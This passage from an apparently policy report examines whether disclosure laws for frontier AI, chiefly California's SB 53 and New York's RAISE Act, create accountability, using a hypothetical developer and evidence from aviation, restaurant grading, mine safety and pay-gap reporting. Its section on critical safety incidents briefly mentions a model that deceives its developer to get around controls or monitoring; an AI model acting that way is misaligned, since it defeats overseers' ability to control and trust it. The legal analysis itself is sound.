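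The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed well over a million reports.

Federal regulations bar the FAA from using reports filed with NASA's programme for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under its stated policy, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

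This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct showing that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. It also does not cover pilots whom the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

Defenders of disclosure without sanctions can use this system to support the earlier point that fining bad conduct gives a developer a reason to hide it. The figures are the same as before: $10 million for the breach, another $10 million for hiding it and a 30% chance of discovery. This time, Larkmoor has released a model before finishing the promised tests, either because someone misread a checklist or because the managers decided to skip them.

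| What carries a penalty | Cost of reporting an accidental breach | Cost of reporting a deliberate breach | Expected cost of hiding either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hiding a breach | $0 | $0 | $3 million |
| Hiding a breach, and the breach itself | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Both, with a waiver for accidental breaches reported promptly | $0 | $10 million | $6 million |

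When only hiding a breach is penalized, Larkmoor is better off admitting either kind of breach. This is the strongest argument for an enforced disclosure duty, and it is a good one if the state mainly wants to learn. But Larkmoor can then skip its tests on purpose, admit it and face no penalty.

The aviation rules resemble the last row. A company that makes an honest mistake does best to report it, while a deliberate breach costs an expected $6 million even if the company hides it. The exception for deliberate violations is essential because Larkmoor could otherwise skip the tests, earn $6 million from the early release, report itself within ten days and keep the money. Even with the exception, the state would need some way to find deliberate breaches, because the company has no financial reason to confess them.

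The aviation system offers only limited support for a law without penalties for conduct. Its waiver for pilots who report mistakes is worth having only because there is a penalty to waive. The FAA writes rules for flying and can ground pilots who break them, so American aviation combines an enforced outside standard with a protected way to report honest mistakes. The waiver also protects individual pilots, who have little to gain from a mistake that could kill them, whereas a company may gain a great deal by releasing a model early.

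#### Publicity also discourages candour

NASA keeps the reporters' names confidential, but reports published under a disclosure law usually carry the developer's name. Suppose an honest public report of a breach would cost Larkmoor $5 million in cancelled contracts, and only hiding a breach carries a fine. Larkmoor hides the breach because the expected cost of doing so is lower, at $4.5 million ($3 million in fines and $1.5 million in contracts).

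Defenders of disclosure without sanctions face a serious difficulty in combining two arguments they might make. The first is that the law restrains developers because bad news will embarrass them and drive away customers. The second is that developers will report bad news because nothing bad will follow. Both can be partly true, but the more defenders rely on one, the less they can rely on the other.

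Legislators can ease the conflict by having developers publish their plans and test results under their own names but report incidents in confidence. SB 53 does something like this by sending incident reports to a state office. Confidential reports would help officials learn about failures, but they would add little accountability, even by Philp's definition, unless officials could also require the developer to explain the failures.

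### Fox's answer of degree

Fox avoids choosing between Philp and Bovens by calling answerability "soft" accountability and answerability plus consequences "hard" accountability. A legislator can say that a bill provides the soft kind without claiming it provides the hard kind.

Fox also divides transparency into "opaque", when institutions release information that doesn't reveal how they actually behave, and "clear", when people have access to reliable information about that behaviour. If Larkmoor writes that it "tests extensively for biological risk", the statement is opaque. If it publishes which tests it ran, how long they took, what the model scored and what score would have stopped the release, the information may be clear, but only if it is reliable, which is hard to know when Larkmoor is the only source.

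This distinction helps in judging a developer that is honest about a weak plan, because its disclosure can be clear even though the plan is poor. Readers learn more about a company from a detailed account of a single afternoon of testing than from ten pages on its commitment to safety.

The Dutch and Danish civil servants do not fit the simple scale that "soft" and "hard" suggest, on which a law gains accountability by adding penalties. Their superiors could punish them but seldom discussed their committee work. The labels also have a practical weakness, because a legislator who has secured soft accountability will be tempted to leave out the word "soft" when announcing it.

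### Someone entitled to ask

Philp's definition is less demanding than Bovens's, but a law that only requires a company to publish documents does not satisfy it, because such a law gives nobody a right to an explanation. Larkmoor can comply by posting its safety plan publicly. If a biologist reads the plan and emails the company to ask why one afternoon is enough, the company can delete her email without answering.

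A good document answers some of the obvious questions in advance, but the company chooses which ones and how far to pursue them. The treasurer's written accounts may include a paragraph about the rising price of slate, which doesn't help a member who wants to know why the contract went to the treasurer's brother.

Another reply is that committees of the US Congress can already subpoena company executives, so Larkmoor may have been accountable in Philp's sense before any state passed a disclosure law. If such a general power is enough, his test is very easy to pass, because the same committees could in principle summon the owner of a bakery. The disclosure law then adds nothing to the right to ask questions, though it may still improve them, since a committee that has read about the afternoon of testing can ask about it directly.

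A legislator would do better to ask who can require answers about the specific matters in the documents, and how easily. A subpoena takes political effort, and a committee with many other concerns may never issue one. An official whose job is to read safety plans could ask routine questions without waiting for a scandal.

The right to ask is also of little use to people who aren't equipped to use it. *Understanding Accountability in Practice*, which draws on research into how citizens make claims on public authorities, stresses the skills and settings that informed citizens need to question those authorities. In frontier AI, even a state office with full legal powers would need staff who could tell a difficult biological weapons test from an easy one. The paper also counts an authority's acceptance of responsibility as a consequence, alongside direct sanctions.

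A legislature could meet Philp's standard without setting any rule for how safe a model must be. It could let a named office send a developer written questions about its published plan, require reasoned answers within thirty days and fine a developer that did not reply. Larkmoor could keep its afternoon of testing, but it would have to defend that choice to someone who understood the subject.

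## Checking the evidence: does disclosure change conduct without penalties?

A state office that made Larkmoor explain its afternoon of testing would satisfy Philp, but a legislator also wants to know whether the company would start testing for longer. Psychologists' experiments on people who expect to justify their decisions help answer that question, as do economists' studies of companies that had to publish facts they would rather have kept quiet. The experiments come closer to isolating the effect of having to explain oneself, because the participants usually had little else to lose. The studies of disclosure laws are better evidence of how companies respond when they may have a great deal to lose.

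### Experiments on people who expect to justify themselves

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case and asked them to judge the defendant's guilt. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. People who did not expect to justify their judgement gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. People who learned this only after reading the evidence relied on first impressions as much as the first group.

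Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the many experiments of this kind and found that accountability can reduce biases, have no effect on them or make them worse, depending on the conditions. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, values accuracy, and cares more about how people reached their decision than about how it turned out.

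Another of Tetlock's experiments, from 1989, suggests why these conditions matter. People who knew their audience's political views shifted their own stated opinions towards those views, while people who did not know them considered more sides of the question. Those who had already committed themselves to an opinion mostly looked for reasons they had been right.

A newer review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments in 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It reports many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave. The most common was that people took longer to decide, which would help at a company that spends only one afternoon on testing. But the review cautions that behavioural findings do not always carry over to public administration, and they may not carry over to companies any better.

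*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with professionals instead of students. Account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised what would be acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Larkmoor's safety researchers could end up in the same position, because they would answer both to the state office and to a chief executive with a release date in mind.

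These results suggest that a disclosure law would work better if a state office asked about the testing plan before Larkmoor had settled on it, without revealing which answer the office hoped to hear. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, after it has made the decisions that matter. Questions about that report would resemble the warning Tetlock gave his third group.

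Judging a company's process also suits AI safety, because a reckless release may do no harm for years. But a company can learn to produce a tidy record of a process it didn't take seriously. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter on how organisations evaluate staff, describes the benefits of judging process and the blind spots in the experimental case for it.

#### Do the experiments involve consequences?

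Lerner and Tetlock's definition of accountability is closer to Bovens's than to Philp's, although the experiments seem to support Philp because nobody fined the participants for a poor justification. They define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others, and add that it usually implies consequences for people who fail to do so satisfactorily. Their examples range from disdainful looks to the loss of one's livelihood or liberty. Most laboratory experiments can impose only the mildest of these consequences.

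So we can't use the experiments to choose between the two definitions, because a follower of Philp can say that explanation worked without a sanction, and a follower of Bovens can say that disapproval is an informal consequence. The experiments do show that mild disapproval is enough to make many individuals think harder when they gain nothing by thinking less. Tetlock's participants earned nothing extra for a hasty judgement, whereas Larkmoor stands to make $6 million by releasing its model early.

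### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections, and from January 1998 it gave every inspected restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 received a card showing its score. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but until then diners had no easy way to learn what they found.

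Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), one of the most cited studies supporting disclosure as a policy, compared restaurants before and after the cards appeared. Once display was compulsory, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

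Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness shown in the hospital figures to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. The rise in scores alone did not prove this, because inspectors knew that customers would now see the scores and might round an 89 up to a 90 to spare a restaurant a B.

#### The salmonella outbreak

Nobody re-examined the hospital result for well over a decade. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader did so in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) because, while planning a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% effect reliably. They extended the five years of hospital data back to 1983 and forward to 2009, and collected the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories.

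The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie estimated the effect of grading by comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, which is reasonable if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. But most of Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so illness had less room to fall there.

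Orange County, just south of Los Angeles, had the outbreak and no grade cards.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grading began in January 1998) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −3.9 |
| Orange County (no grading) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −8.3 |

The answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The comparison with Orange County implies that the cards caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000 people, which nobody believes. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had also introduced grading in 1998, they found much the same "effect". After they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the estimated effect of grading on admissions was close to zero.

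In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, though it remains pronounced against the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This could happen if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The region is also large, with San Diego 120 miles from Los Angeles.

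The reanalysis is the more convincing of the two, but it does not rule out that grading improved health. Its margins of error are wide enough to include a 10% fall in admissions.

#### What remains of the restaurant evidence

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so the revenue result is still good evidence that diners reacted to the cards. The rise in scores is harder to interpret than it was in 2003, because little remains of the evidence that was supposed to rule out lenient inspectors as the explanation. There is some reason to suspect leniency, since Jin and Leslie themselves found that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the threshold for a better grade once customers would see the grades.

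*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later experiment run with the city of San Francisco and the review website Yelp, also found that customers reacted. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut their intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning were less likely to receive another.

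Diners could avoid a dirty restaurant, and the county could also close one that scored below 60 in two consecutive inspections or had a severe problem such as an infestation. Grade cards added the loss of customers to a system in which inspectors already checked restaurants against an outside standard, so they show little about what would happen if restaurants graded themselves.

### Mine safety in company accounts

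On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that mainly concerned banks. The section requires companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with publicly traded shares, to include their mines' serious safety violations in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the company must also notify investors within four business days.

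The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had been publishing safety records on its website since 2000, although Rockefeller said that companies had not previously had to disclose them publicly. Few people looked there, and the mines often appeared under the names of subsidiaries, so finding out which company owned them took some work.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners were required by the law to report safety records to investors with about 23,500 whose owners were not. Both groups faced the same inspectors and the same fines, and the safety records of both were already online. After the law took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the first group of mines relative to the second,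 and injuries fell by 13%. Safer mining was also slower, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The design helps defenders of disclosure because fines applied to both groups, so fines alone cannot explain the difference between them. Something about showing investors the records seems to have mattered.

Christensen and colleagues found that those investors did react, though only slightly. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. According to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, fund ownership fell more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website.

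The share-price reaction does not show that investors alone caused the change. Senior managers had to certify the reports that contained the safety records, so some may have learned things about their own mines that they had been content not to know. Christensen and colleagues also suggest that managers may have felt ashamed. If shame changed their conduct, the case supports Philp more than it seems to from the financial figures.

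#### Doubts about the mining result

The disclosure rule followed a disaster, and the public may have been angrier at large listed owners than at small private ones. Listed companies might then have improved their mines even without the rule. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act of 2006, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference in how the two groups reacted. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, although the public mood may have differed between 2006 and 2010.

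Inspectors might also have gone easier on mines whose citations would now appear in financial reports. If they had done so by downgrading serious violations, minor citations, which companies do not have to report to investors, should have risen at those mines. Christensen and colleagues found no such rise. The injury figures are easier to distort, because mine operators report injuries themselves and a company worried about investors' reactions has a reason to report fewer.

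The 2006 act also created a category of "flagrant" violation, with fines of up to $220,000. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries at coal mines fell by 20% after the agency issued a flagrant violation, while productivity fell by 6%. Comparing this 20% with the 13% for disclosure doesn't show that fines work better, because the 20% describes mines the agency had singled out for punishment, while the 13% describes the average mine whose owner had to report, including many that were already safe.

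The mining study is strong evidence that publicity can add to the effect of penalties, but much weaker evidence that it can replace them. The agency imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011 and could close dangerous mines, so a bad safety record was also a warning of future costs, which gave investors a reason to sell even if they did not care about miners' welfare.

### Pay gaps in Denmark and the UK

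Pay-reporting laws are closer to an AI developer's position in one respect, because the company compiles the figures itself. Since 2007 Danish companies with at least 35 employees have had to prepare pay statistics by sex and share them with staff, if enough men and women do the same kind of work. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues compared companies that had 35 to 50 employees with companies just too small for the law to cover. The gender pay gap narrowed by about two percentage points more at the larger companies, a difference equal to 13% of the earlier gap.

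Women's pay did not rise much, and the gap narrowed mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity fell too, although profits did not. This might count as success if the goal was fairer pay, but not if it was higher pay for women. Disclosure gave companies a reason to improve the published number, and they chose a cheap way to do it. An AI developer that had to publish the number of dangerous-capability tests it ran could similarly raise that number by running more easy ones.

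Since 2018 the UK has gone further, requiring employers with at least 250 staff to publish the average gap between their men's and women's hourly pay on a public website. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Duchini, Simion and colleagues compared employers on either side of that threshold and estimated that publication closed 19% of the gap, again by slowing the growth of men's pay. They also found suggestive evidence that the employers most exposed to public scrutiny reduced their gaps the most.

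British employers are not fined for having a large gender pay gap, but the equality regulator can take them to court for not reporting their figures, so the duty to disclose is enforced. When the government suspended enforcement in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, roughly half as many employers reported as in the previous year. This may show that fewer employers report when there is no penalty for failing to do so, though the suspension came days before the deadline and many personnel departments had more urgent work.

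Staff can punish an employer in ways a regulator cannot, by citing its gender pay gap in pay negotiations or by leaving. In a survey experiment by the economist Jack Blundell, more than half of women said they would take a job paying 2.5% less to avoid an employer with a large gap. Employees who discover that a colleague earns more for equal work can also sue under equal-pay laws that long predate the reporting rules, so pay reporting is not entirely free of penalties.

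Austria is a counterexample. From 2011 it required larger companies to compile reports on men's and women's pay, but the reports were internal and staff had to keep them confidential. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no effect on the gap. Denmark's figures were not posted on a public website either, so wide publicity cannot fully explain why the two countries' results differed. The Austrian result shows that compiling embarrassing figures and showing them to a few insiders is not always enough to narrow the gap.

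### Statements on modern slavery

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 resembles a law on AI safety plans more closely than any of the others, because companies describe their precautions in their own words. Each year, a business with annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement that either describes what it has done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its operations and supply chains or says that it has done nothing.

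The act sets no fine for failing to publish. A government minister can ask a court to order publication, but none had done so by 2021, when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity, reviewed the first five years of reporting. In 2019, an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying. Section 54 comes very close to what this report calls an unenforced disclosure duty.

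The charity concluded that the act had not significantly improved companies' practice. It based this judgement on reading companies' statements. It did not estimate how much forced labour the law prevented, and nobody has the reliable count of forced labour in British supply chains that such an estimate would need. The evidence that the act failed is therefore weaker than the evidence for success in the mining study. The charity's findings are good evidence that many companies ignored a duty to publish, but we can learn little from them about conditions in the factories.

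The modern slavery statements Boohoo had published contributed little when investors and retailers punished the fashion company in 2020. In July, the Sunday Times reported that workers at a Leicester factory making clothes for Boohoo could expect to earn as little as £3.50 an hour, well below the minimum wage. The information came from an undercover reporter, not from the statements. Boohoo's shares lost more than a third of their value within days, and several retailers stopped selling its clothes. Its shoppers seemed less troubled than its investors, as revenue rose by 45% in the six months to the end of August, helped by the pandemic.

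#### Conflict minerals

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act, on supply chains, appears to have done better. It requires companies that report to the SEC to investigate whether their products contain tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, found that companies bought more responsibly when these disclosures received more public attention. Demand for minerals from certified smelters rose, and conflict in the affected mining regions fell.

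Economists disagree about that last effect. Parker and Vadheim, in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), found that armed groups cut off from mining revenue turned to looting civilians. The finding about purchases is more relevant here, and it suggests two differences from section 54. American companies have to look into their supply chains and cannot just report that they did nothing. Outsiders also certify smelters, so customers and campaigners can check a company's claim to buy responsibly.

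### Who could punish the discloser?

The disclosure rules in these laws did not themselves penalise a dirty kitchen, a dangerous mine or a wide pay gap, so it is easy to call each law "transparency without penalties". It is better to ask who could make the company worse off because of what it disclosed, and whether they had both a reason to do so and information they could trust.

| Disclosure | Who produced the information | Who could punish what it revealed | Evidence on conduct |
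|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | County inspectors | Diners, and the county in severe cases | Higher scores, but no reliable evidence of less illness |
| US mine-safety records | Federal inspectors | Investors, and an agency with fines and closures | 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries |
| Danish pay statistics | The employer | Staff, and courts if pay was unequal for equal work | Gap narrowed by 13% |
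| UK pay gaps | The employer | Staff, job applicants and the public, and courts in some cases | Gap narrowed by 19% |
| UK modern slavery statements | The company | Almost nobody, unless someone else exposed abuse | Widespread failure to publish, and little sign of better practice |

Researchers measured improvements in cases where somebody could punish the company for what it disclosed, and the evidence of improvement is weakest where almost nobody could. This fits the view that accountability needs the possibility of consequences. If mine owners made their mines safer because investors might sell, or employers narrowed pay gaps because staff might leave, then disclosure worked through informal consequences, and these cases don't show that having to explain their conduct was enough to restrain them.

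The restaurant case also fits Bovens's definition better than it first seems to, because the inspector was the forum. The inspector examined the kitchen and passed judgement on it, and Bovens allows a forum to leave the consequences to others, here the diners who stayed away. Diners on their own make a poor forum, since a diner who walks past a C in the window has not asked the owner to explain anything.

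The table is weaker evidence against Philp's definition, which requires someone to be able to demand an explanation. None of these laws relied mainly on questioning. Grade cards, safety records and pay figures went to people who might act on them without asking the company anything. The laws therefore provide evidence about disclosure combined with informal consequences, while the experiments provide evidence about explanation when very little is at stake. A fair test of answerability alone would need a company that had to defend its decisions to an informed questioner, stood to gain from behaving badly and would face no consequences for a poor answer. None of the studies described here comes close to meeting those conditions.

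Five laws are also too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more ways than who could punish. Hygiene grades and pay gaps are simple numbers that anyone can compare, whereas modern slavery statements are pages of prose. Some of section 54's poor record may be due to this format. Even customers who cared were unlikely to leave a company over a dull statement, because they could not easily tell whether a rival was any better.

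Larkmoor's framework looks more like a modern slavery statement than a hygiene grade, because it is prose that Larkmoor writes itself. Customers and job applicants could punish a poor plan more easily if they had comparable figures that somebody else had checked.

### What the AI evidence can show so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, is the nearest thing to a long-running record of what AI developers disclose. It scores companies out of 100 on whether they publish facts about their models, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they assessed risks. The California experts took their figures on how little developers disclosed from its 2024 edition.

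The index began as an experiment in embarrassing companies into openness, without any legal requirement to disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited developers to supply information directly. In the December 2025 edition, the average was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall reflects a harder test, since the 2025 edition changed many of the questions. It also added companies that had not taken part before, some of which scored badly, so the averages are not directly comparable. Still, the results give little support to the idea that public rankings steadily push developers towards openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that the leading frontier companies, which scored in the middle, disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very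 low score but have little incentive to disclose more.

A plausible explanation for IBM's result is that its customers could punish it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, many of which have lawyers who want to know where a model's training data came from before signing a contract. Midjourney sells largely to individuals who want to generate images. One comparison proves little, but this is what we would expect if customers' questions influenced companies more than a ranking did.

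Even a perfect score would not show that a company behaved safely. Larkmoor could raise its score by honestly reporting that its testing lasted a single afternoon, without doing any more testing.

The 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline for measuring the law's effect on disclosure. Measuring the effect on conduct will be much harder. Christensen and colleagues could compare mines covered by the disclosure rule with thousands that were not, whereas SB 53 covered only a handful of companies when it passed. Those companies already published much of the material it requires, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply in August 2025. If Larkmoor published a longer report in 2026 than in 2025, a researcher could not easily tell which law had prompted it.

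A convincing study would therefore have to look beyond the documents. It might record how many days each company spent testing a model before release, whether outsiders took part, and how often a bad result delayed the launch. It would also need the same facts from before 2026, many of which the companies hold.

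## Reading a frontier AI disclosure law for information, debate and consequences

Researchers may not know for years how SB 53 has affected safety testing, but anyone can already read what it requires. Bovens's three phases of accountability suggest three questions to ask about such a law. What must the developer disclose, and to whom? Who may question the developer further, and can they compel it to answer? Which acts does the law punish, and how severely?

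The operative sections of a disclosure law show what it provides for information, debate and consequences, because they create the duties and powers. The opening findings explain what legislators hope the law will do. In the operative sections, "shall" creates a duty, as when a company shall publish a plan, while "may" leaves a choice, as when an office may review a report. The most useful step is to check each duty against the penalty clause, usually near the end, because a duty missing from that clause carries no fine under that law.

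### What SB 53 makes a developer disclose

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute in full. Its main duties match up with its penalties like this:

| Duty | Who owes it | Who gets the information | Fine in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | The public | Up to $1 million |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public | Large developers only |
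| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | The public | Up to $1 million |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Up to $1 million |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Large developers only |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Anyone who hears it | Large developers only |
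| Do not punish whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Attorney General, federal authorities or managers | None, but the employee can sue |

Larkmoor must publish a summary of the results from its afternoon of testing, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It need not publish the test data. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

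Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These assessments matter because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. Now the Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

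Developers must also tell the Office about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The term is narrower than it sounds. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkmoor's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, Larkmoor would not have to report the theft unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception to this emphasis on harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts even if nobody gets hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

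The state has sources besides companies' own disclosures. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office, which may review their reports, and employees can blow the whistle. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though the amendments removed contractors from the protection. A Larkmoor researcher with good reason to think that the afternoon of testing created a specific and substantial danger to the public could tell the Attorney General, even if the company had broken no rule and SB 53 provided no fine.

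### Who can ask a developer to explain itself?

SB 53 gives nobody an express right to question a developer about its framework. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the statute gives the office no power to demand more detail. A developer that learns more after filing its first report "may" amend it.

Each transparency report must include a way for people to contact the developer, such as an email address. The biologist who wants to know why one afternoon is enough can use it to send her question, but the law doesn't require the developer to reply.

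The statute requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish its justification along with the new version. But no official has to accept the justification, so a sentence about keeping up with competitors might be enough.

California's Attorney General has a general power, separate from SB 53, to subpoena documents and send written questions when investigating possible breaches of state law. The state could use it to ask whether Larkmoor finished the tests it promised. The power is less suited to asking why Larkmoor promised so few, since a poor plan isn't a breach, but that question could come up if the company had described its testing as rigorous.

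So under Philp's definition, Larkmoor is accountable to the Attorney General for keeping its promises, but SB 53 doesn't seem to make it accountable to anyone for the quality of those promises. The law scores low for discussion on the accountability cube for the same reason. An energetic Attorney General could raise that score in practice, but the statute doesn't require the Attorney General to try.

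### What SB 53 punishes

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines in the table. The size of each fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million.

The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an honest but careless claim can still lead to a fine.

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If Larkmoor skips five promised tests before one release, the Attorney General might count five violations, while Larkmoor's lawyers would count one. Depending on the count, the maximum fine could be $1 million or $5 million.

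How much of a framework the state can enforce also depends on how the company words it. A court can check whether a company kept the promise "We will complete these tests before release," but "We generally expect to complete these tests before release" commits it to very little, and a company with good lawyers will know this when it drafts its framework.

#### Changing the framework

SB 53 lets large developers change their frameworks at any time, so a company can delete a promise it finds inconvenient. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and the justification within 30 days.

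Suppose Larkmoor decides on 1 March to drop its promise to finish the biological weapons tests. It releases the model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. Larkmoor would argue that it had followed the new framework, which it had already adopted. The Attorney General would argue that the published promise still applied on the day of release. The law's text supports either argument, so a court would have to decide.

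Larkmoor would still have to publish its transparency report by 2 March. The report has to summarise the tests Larkmoor ran, so an attentive reader could compare it with the old framework and notice the gap. If Larkmoor published the weaker framework first and released the model the next day, it would have no obvious legal problem, and the public would learn only that it had withdrawn its promise, not that it had broken it.

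#### Smaller developers

SB 53 imposes no fine on a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, even if it hides a critical incident or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. Its disclosure duties are therefore unenforced, though its employees can enforce the whistleblower rules in court.

"Smaller" refers to a company's sales, not to the power of its model or how much cash it has. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model above the 10^26 threshold and still count as small because it had not yet sold anything.

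Other laws may fill part of this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. It is uncertain whether a court would let prosecutors use the Unfair Competition Law against a developer that the Legislature left out of SB 53's penalty clause.

### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The laws share much of their wording, including the thresholds, the ten topics and the gap for smaller developers. They differ mostly in who can look into what the developer writes.

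#### A New York office with room to ask

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) treats the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 as the final version. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. As in California, only large developers can be fined, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

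The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than SB 53 in some small ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, so a vague one might not comply. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A Californian developer can replace quarterly reports on internal use with a schedule of its own, but a New York developer needs the state's agreement to do so.

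The larger difference is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The big developers pay its running costs, so it should be able to hire people who understand the reports. Each company must name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from government, though the act doesn't explicitly require that person to answer them.

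But the office can write regulations, and the act specifically invites it to consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. A rule requiring companies to explain their test results in writing might fit within that power. If the office adopts such rules, it could question developers without the state passing another law. Until then, New York's score for discussion is hardly higher than California's.

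#### An auditor in Illinois

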